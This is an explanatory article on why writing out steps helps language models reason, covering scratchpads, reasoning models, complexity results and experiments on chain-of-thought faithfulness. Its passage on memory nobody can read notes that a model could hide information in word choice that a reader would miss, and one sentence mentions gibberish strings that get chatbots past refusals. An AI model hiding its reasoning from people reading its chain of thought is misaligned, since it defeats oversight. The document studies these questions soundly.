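# Whether writing and self-explanation improve reasoning in language models

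## What it means for a language model to write before it answers

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, predicts how a text continues. Around 2021 researchers began to report that these models solve multi-step problems more often when they first write out the intermediate steps, and AI companies have since trained models to do so at length. Models also explain answers they have already given, review failed attempts and write notes for their own later use. Researchers disagree about why the writing helps and whether it accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

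### One token at a time

A model does not handle whole sentences, or even whole words. A separate program first cuts the text into tokens, each of them a word or part of a word. The model takes the sequence of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To do this it runs the input once through all its layers, and one such run is a forward pass. *Future Lens* (2023), a study of how much one internal state reveals about later tokens, writes the pass as

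$$G(x) = D(b_L(\cdots(b_2(b_1(E(x))))\cdots))$$

Here $E$ turns the tokens $x$ into lists of numbers, each $b$ is a layer applied to the previous layer's output, and $D$ turns the last layer's output into probabilities. The number of layers, $L$, is the same for hard and easy tokens.

Each pass through the model yields one token. The software running the model takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. It then appends the token to the input and runs the model again, repeating until a special token marks the end (*AdaSD*, 2025). *Large Language Models explained briefly* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) compares this to finishing a film script with its last part torn off. You feed in the script so far, add the predicted word, and feed in the longer script. The user's question and the model's own output form one sequence, called the context, and the next pass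 takes in both.

Each token the model writes becomes input to everything after it but doesn't change anything before it. The model can correct a mistake later in the text but can't erase it, so the mistake stays in the context. Later passes can also use the internal states that the network computed over earlier tokens, as well as the text itself, which matters for one of the disputes below.

### The same problem, answered twice

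A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have now? *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows a model's responses to this problem under two prompts, each beginning with a solved example about tennis balls. In the first, called direct answering, the example showed only its answer, and the model replied with only an answer, 27. In the second, the example showed its working, and the model wrote its own working, 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, before answering 9. The text between the question and the final answer is called the chain of thought.

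| What the model has to write next | What it can read by then | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering: the answer | The question, with 23, 20 and 6 | Subtract 20 from 23, keep the result, add 6 |
| Chain of thought: the result of "23 − 20 =" | The question and the unfinished equation | One subtraction |
| Chain of thought: the result of "3 + 6 =" | All of that, plus the 3 | One addition |
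| Chain of thought: the final answer | All of that, plus the 9 | Copy the 9 |

(The model also has to work out that using apples means subtracting, which happens when it writes "23 − 20" in the first place.)

In the direct version, the number 3 never appears in the context. If the model computes it at all, it does so in its internal states, and multi-step work of this kind is called latent reasoning. In the other version, the model writes the 3 as a token, and a later pass can use it like any number in the question. Reasoning whose intermediate results pass through text in this way is called externalised reasoning. Errors can carry forward in the same way. If the model had written 4 instead of 3, the next pass would have continued from "4 + 6 =", and 10 would have been the natural continuation. A single failed example is weak evidence about models in general, and many models could get 9 here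 without writing anything first.

### From scratchpads to reasoning models

Users noticed the effect before researchers published on it. The *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, a list of links on the writer Gwern's website, includes a 2020 post that recommends having GPT-3, an OpenAI model from that year, add an "internal monologue" in parentheses.

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) were probably the first in this line of research to describe the idea in terms of forward passes, in *Show Your Work*. They argued that models fail at long calculations partly because answering directly means doing the whole calculation in one pass, and they trained models to write the steps into a "scratchpad" first. For 29 + 57, the scratchpad records that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8. After training on sums of up to eight digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely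 on nine and ten digits, while models with one improved as they grew larger. On evaluating polynomials, a model shown only four worked examples got 20.1% correct with a scratchpad, up from 8.8% without. But with just 374 programming tasks to train on, a model that traced each program line by line predicted the program's output correctly 5% of the time, against 10% for one that predicted it directly. Presumably the model has to be able to write the steps reliably for them to help.

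Instead of training a model to write out its reasoning, Wei and colleagues put eight worked examples in the prompt, with the reasoning written by hand. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, the score of Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. The 8-billion-parameter version fell from 4.9% to 4.1%, and small models in general wrote fluent chains of thought that made no sense. In a forward pass, scratchpads and chains of thought are both simply earlier tokens, though a recent survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), fairly distinguishes the two formats by describing a scratchpad as a workspace for storing and reusing results.

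Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then dropped the examples too. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, which raised an OpenAI model's accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. Their procedure prompts the model twice, which makes it easy to see that the model's own text returns as ordinary input. The first prompt produces the reasoning, and the second consists of the question, that reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is".

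Prompting brings out what a model can already do. The next step was to train models to reason in writing before they answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, to write a long chain of thought before it responds. By then the best models did so well on GSM8K that their scores no longer distinguished them, so OpenAI used AIME, a hard exam for American high-school students. On the 2024 papers o1 averaged 74% and the earlier GPT-4o 12%. This gap doesn't measure the effect of writing, because the two models were trained differently and GPT-4o can also write out steps.

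OpenAI gave little detail about the training. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gave a good deal. For a first model, R1-Zero, the company started from its base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, skipped the usual stage of supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate example responses) before the reinforcement learning, and told the model to write its reasoning between two markers, then the answer. The reward had two parts: one for a correct final answer, one for using the markers. For each question the model produced 16 outputs, and the training procedure scored each output against the rest of its group:

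$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$ and $G$ is 16. Suppose all 16 use the markers and 4 reach the right answer. Each of the 4 then scores about +1.73 and each of the other 12 about −0.58, and training makes outputs like the 4 more probable and outputs like the 12 less so. The score attaches to the output as a whole. A chain with a blunder in the middle that still lands on the right answer earns exactly as much as a clean one.

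R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the training run. Its chains of thought grew longer and came to include checks and changes of approach that the training did not directly reward. They also mixed English and Chinese, so for the later R1 model DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language. This made the chains easier to read, but DeepSeek found that it slightly lowered performance.

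A model trained in this way, to write a long chain of thought before answering, is a reasoning model.

### Kinds of writing

A chain of thought can affect the answer because the model writes it first, whereas an explanation written after the answer can't. Wei and colleagues distinguish their method from earlier work on explanations, in which models explained a prediction alongside or after making it, mainly so that people could understand it. They wanted the steps to help the model reach the answer.

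An explanation can still affect what comes after it. *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds* (Lombrozo, 2024) includes an exchange in which a user asks GPT-4 whether 420 is 60% of 700. The model answers no, calculates that 0.60 × 700 is 420, and then retracts its first answer. Because the calculation came after the first answer, it could affect only the second. It is also a small example of self-explanation, a learner's or model's own account of why a statement, step or answer holds.

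Some writing explains the input instead. In one of the worked examples that Wei and colleagues used for a robot task, a person asks for something that isn't a fruit. The chain of thought first restates this as a request for something *to eat* that isn't a fruit, then names an energy bar. The restatement adds a guess that the person wants food, and the plan depends on that guess.

Reflection is text in which a model reviews its own earlier attempt before trying again. While solving an equation with nested square roots, R1-Zero wrote "wait" several times and went back to squaring both sides. In this example, the attempt and the review are part of the same chain of thought. In other systems, the review comes after the attempt has ended, and perhaps failed, and is added to the prompt for a new attempt.

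A reflective summary is a condensed note on earlier work that the model later reads in place of the full record. The difference from the other kinds is that it takes something away. A chain of thought only adds to the context, but once a summary has replaced the record, a detail missing from the summary is missing for every later pass. (OpenAI also shows users a summary of o1's chain of thought, having decided to hide the chain itself. That summary is for people to read, so it isn't a reflective summary in this sense.)

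### Three questions that are easy to run together

1. Does producing text change the answer?
2. Does the content of the text matter?
3. Does the text report what happened inside the model?

PaLM's jump on GSM8K shows that producing text before answering helps, at least for that model and those problems. It doesn't show whether the content of the text matters, because writing a chain of thought also gives the model extra forward passes, and those alone might explain the gain. Wei and colleagues tested this with LaMDA, another Google model, which scored 6.5% on GSM8K when it answered directly and 14.3% with a chain of thought. It scored 6.4% when prompted to write a row of dots instead, as long as the equation the problem needed, and 6.1% when the reasoning came after the answer. So for LaMDA, both the content of the reasoning and its position before the answer mattered. However, the dots test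 shows only that dots didn't help a model that no one had trained to use them.

Question 2 is about causal dependence, the degree to which changing the written text changes the final answer. Question 3 is about faithfulness, the degree to which the text reports the factors and steps that produced the answer. Another LaMDA output shows how much the two can differ. The model had to work out how many of 36 sunbathing penguins are still sunbathing after a third go for a swim and another third go into a cave to eat. It wrote that a third is 12 penguins, that another third is 12 penguins, and that the answer is 12. The answer is correct, but the chain never subtracts anything from 36.

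Wei and colleagues classed this as "correct by chance", which assumes that the model repeated the last number it had written. If so, the answer depended heavily on the text, even though the text gave no reason for it. The model may instead have done the subtraction internally without writing it down, which would have produced the same text. Such chains were rare here (one among 50 correct answers according to the paper's appendix, two according to its main text), but the authors found that faulty reasoning was much more likely to lead to correct answers on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, which are easier to guess.

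An explanation can also be true without affecting the answer. For example, a model might answer 12 to 7 + 5 and then write that it added the two numbers, which could be true but came too late to change the answer.

Writing that looks sensible doesn't necessarily help a model answer correctly. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday matters, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6% when the model wrote out its reasoning first, although Kojima and colleagues found that many of its chains of reasoning were logically sound or contained only mistakes a person might make.

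OpenAI hoped that people could monitor o1 by reading its hidden chain of thought, assuming the chain was "faithful and legible". Neither high exam scores nor a reward based only on the final answer and the format establishes that this condition holds.

### Four views

Four views of what the writing does recur in the research. They can be compatible, since a model might depend on its written steps in a long calculation but use them only to justify an answer it already had to an easy question.

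- The written steps carry out the reasoning: intermediate results pass through the text, and the answer is built from them.
- The text helps for reasons other than its meaning, for instance because more tokens bring more forward passes.
- The model has settled its answer before it starts to write, and the text justifies that answer.
- Writing helps models as it helps people, who often understand something better after explaining it to themselves, a parallel that Lombrozo draws while granting that the mechanisms "surely differ".

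## The view that the written steps carry out the reasoning

On this view, a chain of thought is the model's working memory. One argument for this is based on how the network is built, and another on what its training data contain. Measurements of how a model's chance of success changes as it writes also provide some direct evidence.

### A fixed number of layers

During a forward pass, the network holds an internal state for every token and updates each one once per layer. Each update can draw on the states one layer below, at the same token and at earlier ones. A network with three layers can make three updates in a row before it produces the next token. A longer question gives it more tokens to process in parallel but no extra layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a pass that gets wider but never deeper. To make more updates in a row, the model has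 to write a token and take it back in as input.

Later passes can reuse the internal states from earlier tokens, but this doesn't add depth. The software keeps those states only to save time, and one fresh pass over the whole text so far would compute them again. So if earlier passes have achieved anything that a single pass couldn't, it must reach the next pass through the tokens they produced.

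Five boxes hold a key, a ring, a coin, a bead and a nut. Someone swaps the contents of two boxes at a time, six times, and then asks what is in box 4.

| Boxes swapped | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Box 4 | Box 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | key | ring | coin | bead | nut |
| 1 and 2 | ring | key | coin | bead | nut |
| 2 and 4 | ring | bead | coin | key | nut |
| 3 and 5 | ring | bead | nut | key | coin |
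| 1 and 4 | key | bead | nut | ring | coin |
| 2 and 3 | key | nut | bead | ring | coin |
| 4 and 5 | key | nut | bead | coin | ring |

A model that writes out every row needs only the previous row and the next swap to produce each new one. It can then copy the final answer, the coin, from the last row. If the list had six hundred swaps, the chain would be a hundred times longer, but no single step would be harder.

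A model that answers directly has to get from the list of swaps to "coin" in one pass. It can merge swaps, so it doesn't need a layer for each one. The first two swaps together amount to one rearrangement, as do the third and fourth, and the network can work out all such pairs at the same time. Six swaps become three rearrangements, then two, then one. A thousand swaps take ten rounds of merging. The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the list, but the number of layers is fixed, so a long enough list needs more rounds than the layers can carry out.

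(The choice of five objects matters. With four, mathematicians know a shortcut, based on counting, that gets by with a fixed number of rounds. With five, nobody has found one.)

### What the theorems say

Complexity theorists study this kind of limit with circuits. A circuit passes bits through AND, OR and NOT gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. The class AC0 contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, provided the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. The class TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1 and so make counting easy. Roughly, TC0 contains the problems that a machine can solve in a fixed number of rounds if it can count and do many operations at once in each round.

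Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that fits this description well. Merrill and Sabharwal had earlier shown that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC0. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), they ask what it gains from writing $t$ tokens first, where $t$ may depend on the input length $n$.

| Tokens written before the answer | For an input of 1,000 tokens | What a transformer can solve |
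|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | At most TC0 |
| In proportion to $\log n$ | About 10 | At most the problems that need very little memory (the class L) |
| In proportion to $n$ | About 1,000 | Everything a finite automaton can do, including the boxes |
| In proportion to $n^2$ | About 1,000,000 | Also whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Depends on the power | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time (the class P) |

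A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states that reads its input one symbol at a time and looks up its next state in a table. The boxes form an automaton with 120 states, one for each possible arrangement. Merrill and Sabharwal show by construction that a transformer can run any automaton. Their transformer writes the automaton's current state as a token. In the next pass, it fetches the next input symbol, looks up the new state and writes that.

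For general computation, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. At each step, the transformer writes only what changed, rather than the whole tape: the machine's new state, the symbols written and the direction of movement. The chain of thought therefore serves as the machine's memory, stored as a list of edits. To find out what a cell holds, a later pass looks for the most recent change to that cell.

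The general result is

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t + \log n)$$

where $\mathsf{CoT}(t)$ is the set of problems that some transformer solves after writing $t$ tokens, $\mathsf{TIME}(t)$ the set that a Turing machine solves in about $t$ steps, and $\mathsf{SPACE}(t + \log n)$ the set that it solves with about $t + \log n$ cells of memory. So each written token is worth at least one step of ordinary computation, and a chain of $t$ tokens gives the model hardly more than $t$ cells of memory. The proof of the second part rests on the point about internal states made above. A machine that imitates the transformer has to keep only the tokens and can wipe everything else after each one.

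Short chains gain little. Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify any concrete problem on which a logarithmic number of steps would help.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, reach similar conclusions under a stricter assumption. Merrill and Sabharwal let the precision of the numbers inside the network grow slowly with the length of the text. Li and colleagues fix it, as real hardware does, and show that a transformer without written steps can then solve only problems in AC0, a smaller class than TC0. With $T$ written steps, a transformer can solve any problem that a circuit with $T$ gates can solve, by writing out the gates' values one after another.

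In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023), Guhao Feng and colleagues prove that a transformer with four layers and five attention heads per layer (the parts that draw on earlier tokens) can write out the solution of a system of linear equations in arithmetic modulo a prime number. The number of layers and the size of the internal states stay the same however many variables the system has. According to the summary in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024), they also show that a transformer of fixed depth can't give the answer directly unless its size grows faster than any power of the input length.

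The results about what a transformer can do rest on different conditions from the results about what it can't. Merrill and Sabharwal show what a chain makes possible by assuming an idealised kind of attention, which spreads its weight evenly over the tokens it selects, and a small change to how the network rescales its internal states. Their upper limits hold without these assumptions. However, nobody has proved that the box problem lies outside TC0. If it lay inside, so would every problem in the class NC1, which allows circuits whose depth grows with $\log n$. Most theorists believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1, but this is a conjecture.

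The theorems also concern the worst case. A transformer counts as failing to solve a problem if it gets even one input wrong, and that input may be far longer than anything a user would type. The positive results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them, as Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge.

### What trained networks do

Li and colleagues trained transformers on four tasks, with and without a chain of thought. One was adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division. This task is in TC0, so a shallow network should be able to do it without a chain, and in the simplest case a single layer was enough. The others were combining rearrangements (as in the boxes example), repeatedly squaring a number while keeping only a remainder, and evaluating circuits. On these three, networks without a chain either needed a great many layers or failed, while fairly shallow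 networks with a chain succeeded.

He and colleagues go further and try to replace the worst case with an average. They define the *ceiling* of a task as the highest average accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit of reasonable size can reach over the task's inputs. If someone lets a model write its chain and then replaces the chain with text that doesn't depend on it, the model has only a fixed number of passes to compute its answer. Those passes amount to a fixed-depth circuit, so the model's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, however it was trained.

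The main test by He and colleagues uses sequences of rearrangements of five objects, each drawn at random from the 60 that an even number of swaps can produce. They put the ceiling at chance, 1 in 60 (1.7%). This ceiling has to rest on the conjecture about TC0 and NC1, because proving it without assuming the conjecture would settle the conjecture. Small transformers that learned to write the running result after every rearrangement were right every time, for sequences of up to 128 rearrangements. When the researchers replaced those written results with filler tokens, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, which is about chance.

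Networks that never wrote a chain of thought could track only a limited number of rearrangements: about 8 with two layers, about 30 with four, and about 110 with eight. This is much what the depth argument predicts. The networks didn't lack feedback, since they received the correct running result at every position during training.

Two other results from the same experiments fit this view less well. He and colleagues also trained networks to write only every $k$-th running result, so that each step had to combine $k$ rearrangements. All of these networks stayed at chance. The researchers conclude that a chain helps only when its length grows with the input, but a chain that skips some results still grows with the input. A four-layer network that can follow about 30 rearrangements in one pass should also have enough depth to combine a few, so this looks like a failure of training.

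In the other case, a fixed-depth circuit can handle the objects and moves perfectly, so a network shouldn't need a chain. Without one, the networks got 25% right on long sequences. They had learned the part of the task that needs only counting, which narrows 60 possible answers to 4, and they guessed among those. With a chain, they got everything right. So writing can make a large difference even when depth isn't the obstacle, perhaps because short steps are easier to learn.

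He and colleagues gave a text version of the five-object task to Qwen3 models, open-weight reasoning models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They described an object with 60 possible orientations, listed what each rotation does to each orientation, and asked for the final orientation. When it could finish its chain of thought, the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. No model exceeded 7.5% beyond eight rotations. With no chain, or with filler in its place, every model scored 3% or less at every length.

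Four rotations are well within the depth limit, since a two-layer network trained for the purpose can follow eight. The Qwen3 models presumably failed without a chain because their training had not taught them to do these lookups in a single pass. Their failures on longer sequences show that, although linear chains are enough in theory, the model still has to write each step correctly. One wrong row in the table of boxes makes all the rows below it wrong. According to the same summary of their work, Feng and colleagues similarly found that networks that had learned to write out arithmetic with up to 15 numbers could extend this only to 18.

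Nobody knows the ceiling for ordinary mathematics problems. When He and colleagues erased the chains of four open reasoning models and made the models answer at once, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME exam fell by 82 points. Shuffling the sentences of the chain lowered accuracy by at most 4.5 points, while shuffling the tokens lowered it as much as erasing the whole chain. But a chain with shuffled sentences still contains the sentence that states the answer, which the model can copy in its last pass. So the experiment establishes that the model takes its final answer from the chain, but it can't establish that the earlier sentences produced that answer.

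### Facts that never appear together

The depth argument barely applies to short questions. Prystawski and colleagues made another argument in 2023 that applies to some of them. They argued that writing helps when the training data connect two things only through a third. Lombrozo gives a useful summary of this argument.

Suppose a model has read many texts about a harbour town. Some mention that a sea wind tends to bring fog, and others that fog tends to delay the ferry. No text mentions the wind and the ferry together. Call the sea wind $A$, the fog $B$ and a late ferry $C$, with these probabilities:

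- $p(B \mid A) = 0.9$, the chance of fog given a sea wind
- $p(C \mid B) = 0.8$, the chance of a late ferry given fog
- $p(C \mid \text{not } B) = 0.1$, the chance of a late ferry without fog
- $p(B) = 0.5$, the chance of fog on any given day

A user asks how likely the ferry is to be late when the wind blows from the sea. If the wind affects the ferry only through the fog, the answer is

$$p(C \mid A) = 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.73$$

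A model that has never learned any link between wind and ferries may ignore the wind and fall back on how often the ferry is late in general:

$$p(C) = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.45$$

Writing the intermediate step lets the model use the associations it does have. When asked about the weather first, it writes "fog" nine times out of ten. With "fog" in the context, the next question is one its training data covered well. A chain that mentions fog leads to 0.8 and one that rules it out leads to 0.1. The correct figure, 0.73, is the average over many chains, and no single chain gives it.

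The condition about the fog matters too. Strong winds also raise waves, and if waves delay ferries on clear days, the chance of a late ferry depends on the wind in a way the chain leaves out. The calculated 0.73 would then be too low.

None of this needs much network depth. A network could do the sum in one pass, and would probably learn to if its training text often mentioned winds and ferries together, but nothing in the text rewards it for making the connection. This argument complements the one about layers. It also predicts more specifically that the written step has to name the right intermediate, since a remark about ticket prices would give the model the same number of extra passes and leave it at 0.45.

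Prystawski and colleagues trained models on data with different statistical structures to test when step-by-step answers help. Lombrozo reports that they found, both mathematically and in experiments, that such answers help when the data come in local clusters of related variables, so that the model can link distant variables through the ones between them. It is harder to say how much of the benefit in a large commercial model comes from this linking, because that would require examining the training data closely to see which facts appear together. Lombrozo treats the linking as one of several likely causes.

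### How a partial chain changes the odds

If the written steps do the work, a good step ought to make the right answer more likely. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, measured this directly. They define the *potential* of a partial chain of thought as the probability that the model reaches the correct answer if it continues from that point:

$$\text{pot}(c_{<t};\, x) = P(y = y^* \mid c_{<t},\, x)$$

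Here $x$ is the question, $c_{<t}$ the chain up to token $t$, $y$ the model's eventual answer and $y^*$ the correct one. To estimate the potential, they cut a chain at some point, had the model finish it 128 times and calculated the fraction of answers that were correct. If 32 of the 128 are correct, the potential is 0.25. If the model then writes one more line and 96 of 128 continuations from there are correct, that line has raised the potential to 0.75.

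The paper proves that among chains that end in the right answer, the average potential never falls from one token to the next. This doesn't support the view that the written steps carry out the reasoning, because the proof covers only successful runs and so holds for any process that writes one token at a time, sensible or not. The relevant evidence is how the potential moves in individual chains.

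It moves erratically. The main experiment used 128 attempts at each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME and kept only the correct attempts on problems that the model sometimes got wrong.

| Model | Steady increase | Sharp fall | Sharp rise | Rise only at the very end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 5% | 40% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 9.5% | 62% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 36% | 18% | 36% | 0% |
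| Llama3.1-70B | 17% | 40% | 37% | 5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 15% | 33% | 46% | 6% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (reasoning) | 15% | 41% | 55% | 10% |

The paper's text says that half the chains increase steadily, but the share in its own figures is between 15% and 45%. The text also says that reasoning models have more of the sharp falls, which is true compared with the two Qwen2.5 models but not compared with Llama.

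Many of the sharp rises are what one would expect from the working-memory view. On a problem about a box, the potential for Qwen2.5-7B rose when the model deduced that two of the sides had to be equal, and again when it found the root of a cubic equation. Before that, the potential had fallen steeply when the model tried a standard inequality, a reasonable idea that gives too weak a bound for this problem. This chain recovered, though most continuations from that point did worse than before. Bachmann and colleagues call such detours tangents.

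Other changes in potential are harder to explain. In one AIME problem, Aya walks 9 kilometres and stops at a coffee shop. The solver has to set up two equations, find her walking speed $s$, and then find the number of minutes $t$ she spends in the shop. A Qwen2.5 model's potential barely changed while it set up the equations and found $s$, but rose sharply when it substituted $s$ to get $t$, even though a person would find the substitution easier than the earlier steps.

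Text in a flat stretch may still be useful. If the model can do a long multiplication reliably, writing it out won't raise the potential, because continuations from just before the multiplication would have got it right as well. Potential measures where the model might have gone wrong, so it can miss steps that the answer depends on.

Rises that come only at the end are harder to explain on this view. In one chain, Qwen3-0.6B reasoned at length with no gain in potential, then gave the correct answer, 80, and wrote that its reasoning didn't support it. Competition answers are usually whole numbers, and the model seems to have guessed, with no visible help from the text before. On AIME, such chains were most common in the small Qwen2.5 models. They were rare on MATH-500, at under 2% for every model, and common on GPQA, which has multiple-choice science questions where a guess has a one-in-four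 chance of being right.

Bachmann and colleagues also built chains by generating several candidate passages at each point and keeping the one with the highest potential. In the resulting chains, potential rose almost steadily and there was much less unhelpful text. So the models can use text in which nearly every passage helps, even though they don't usually write that way.

### Memory that nobody else can read

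The theorems put no restriction on what the tokens look like. A model tracking the five boxes could use 120 arbitrary words, one for each arrangement, and write "lamp, river, seven, lamp". This would work perfectly as working memory, but a reader would learn nothing from it. He and colleagues point out that none of their results requires a chain to be faithful or readable. Even a chain in ordinary-looking English could carry information that a reader would miss, since a model could in principle store it in its choice between two synonyms.

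There are small signs that the wording of real chains affects the result, separately from the ideas it expresses. One AIME problem asks for a set of numbers that the solver can find by writing 2024 as a sum of powers of 2. Qwen2.5-7B's potential rose when it reached this idea, then jumped again at the word "corresponding". Bachmann and colleagues suspect that the word made the model state the numbers at once. Without it, the model tended to continue with needless calculations and get them wrong.

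But one model's chain can help another, which would be surprising if models mostly used private codes. Bachmann and colleagues gave weak models the start of a stronger model's chain and had them finish the problem. With as little as 20% of the chain, the weak models solved AIME problems they had previously failed. Qwen3-0.6B benefited from the chains of its larger relative Qwen3-32B, and from those of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that writes very differently.

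Some of this gain could come from copying. He and colleagues found that the first quarter of Qwen3-32B's chain already contained the correct answer on about 16% of the 2024 AIME problems, and a weak model might simply copy it. The transfer test used a different year's exam, so this figure is only a rough guide. But copying seems unlikely to explain the whole gain, and a chain from an unrelated model can help in other ways only if both models process at least some of its content similarly. Qwen3-0.6B did gain more from a related model's chains than from OpenAI's, perhaps because the related models tend to use similar wording or just because the style was more familiar.

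## The view that the text helps for reasons other than its meaning

A chain of thought could work as memory even if nobody could read it, so a readable one may help for reasons other than the meaning a reader finds in it. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his colleagues make this argument in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025). They object to calling the text thought and call it "intermediate tokens" instead. When R1 writes "aha", they don't take it as a sign that the model has realised something.

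The group's main experiments are in *Beyond Semantics* by Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. They claim that intermediate tokens can raise accuracy without being valid reasoning. They don't deny that the tokens can have a meaning, but they say the tokens don't need one. One clear example would establish this, but it would leave open whether meaning matters in the models people use.

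As a speculation, Valmeekam and colleagues suggest thinking of the tokens as an addition to the prompt. For a task $T$, there may be some extra text $A$ for which

$$P(\text{solved} \mid T + A) > P(\text{solved} \mid T)$$

On this view, a reasoning model has learned to write text $A$ that is useful to itself, but $A$ need not make sense to people. For example, some strings of gibberish make chatbots answer requests they would otherwise refuse.

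*State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes reasoning tokens from reasoning text, which is the same tokens as an English reader understands them. This fits the working-memory view, which also doesn't require the text to be readable. Kambhampati's group makes a stronger claim that is harder to show, that text can help even when it carries nothing relevant.

### Mazes with a checkable chain of thought

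Valmeekam and colleagues chose a task in which a program can check every line of the chain. Each problem is a 30-by-30 grid in which some cells are walls. The model has to give a route from a start cell to a goal cell that doesn't cross a wall, but the route needn't be the shortest.

The chains come from A\*, a standard search algorithm. For each cell it reaches, A\* adds the number of steps from the start, $g$, to an estimate of the steps remaining, $h$:

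$$f = g + h$$

Here $h$ is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A\* keeps an open list of cells to explore, always takes the one with the smallest $f$, and adds its neighbours to the list. Suppose the start is (1,3) and the goal is (2,5). The neighbour (1,4) is one step from the start and two from the goal, so its $f$ is 3. The neighbour (0,3) is one step from the start and four from the goal, so its $f$ is 5, and A\* explores (1,4) first. The algorithm prints "create 1 4 c1 c2" when it adds (1,4) to the list and "close 1 4 c1 c2" when it takes it off. The trace is a few thousand tokens of these lines and serves as the chain of thought.

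The researchers took the design of a small Qwen2.5 model, cut the vocabulary to 944 tokens and set the remaining parameters, about 380 million, to random values. They then trained it on 500,000 mazes, each with its A\* trace and a correct route. Their program checks a trace the model wrote by replaying it and keeping its own open and closed lists. It rejects the trace if the model steps into a wall, adds a cell that isn't next to the last closed one, closes a cell that isn't on the open list, never reaches the goal, or gives a route that differs from the one the trace leads to.

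One model solved 79.9% of mazes like those in its training, and 97.7% of its correct routes had valid traces. Another model, trained on mazes with randomly scattered walls, solved 56.2% of that kind, and 81.1% of its correct routes had valid traces. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that trace validity doesn't reliably predict a correct answer. That seems a little strong given the 97.7%, especially since a single error makes a whole trace invalid. But the link weakened when the researchers tested a model on mazes that needed longer searches than any in its training. In the hardest group, its accuracy fell to 16.2%, and only about half of its correct routes had valid traces.

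They then shuffled the traces so that each maze was paired with the search record of a different maze, and trained new models on the shuffled data.

| Training data | Mazes like the training ones | Mazes with long corridors | Open caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free mazes, routes only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Loop-free mazes, correct traces | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Loop-free mazes, swapped traces | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |
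| Scattered walls, correct traces | 56.2% | 19.9% | 62.1% |
| Scattered walls, swapped traces | 89.1% | 29.0% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. They wrote what looked like the search record of a different maze, but in most tests they then gave the right route for the actual maze at least as often as the other models did. A second training run on mazes with scattered walls, from different random starting values, gave the same pattern.

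Another maze's trace may help because it gives the model thousands of extra passes before it has to answer. Predicting traces may also teach the model about grids in general, such as which cells are neighbours. In that case the benefit comes from training, and the model may not need to write a trace before answering. Comparing training sets can't separate these explanations. Someone would have to stop a trained model from writing the trace and see whether it still finds the route.

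Another experiment, on a smaller set of mazes, suggests that consistency matters. When the researchers swapped only some of the traces, accuracy fell and then rose as the share of swapped traces grew. A model may learn more easily that the trace is never about its maze than that it sometimes is.

Next, the researchers applied the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek used for R1. The loop-free model with correct traces improved from 79.9% to 89.6%, and when its route was correct, its trace was still almost always valid. The scattered-walls model improved from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct routes with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The models with swapped traces also improved, reaching 99.5% and 98.5% on their own kinds of maze, but still produced no valid traces. So the training improved the routes whether or not the traces were valid.

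They also tested whether a longer trace means the model is doing more work. The rank correlation between the length of the model's trace and the length of the real A\* search was 0.98 on familiar mazes but 0.02 on unfamiliar ones. When the start and goal lay in open space, which makes the problem trivial, the model solved 5 out of 100 grids and often kept writing until it reached its length limit.

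### Dots and counting

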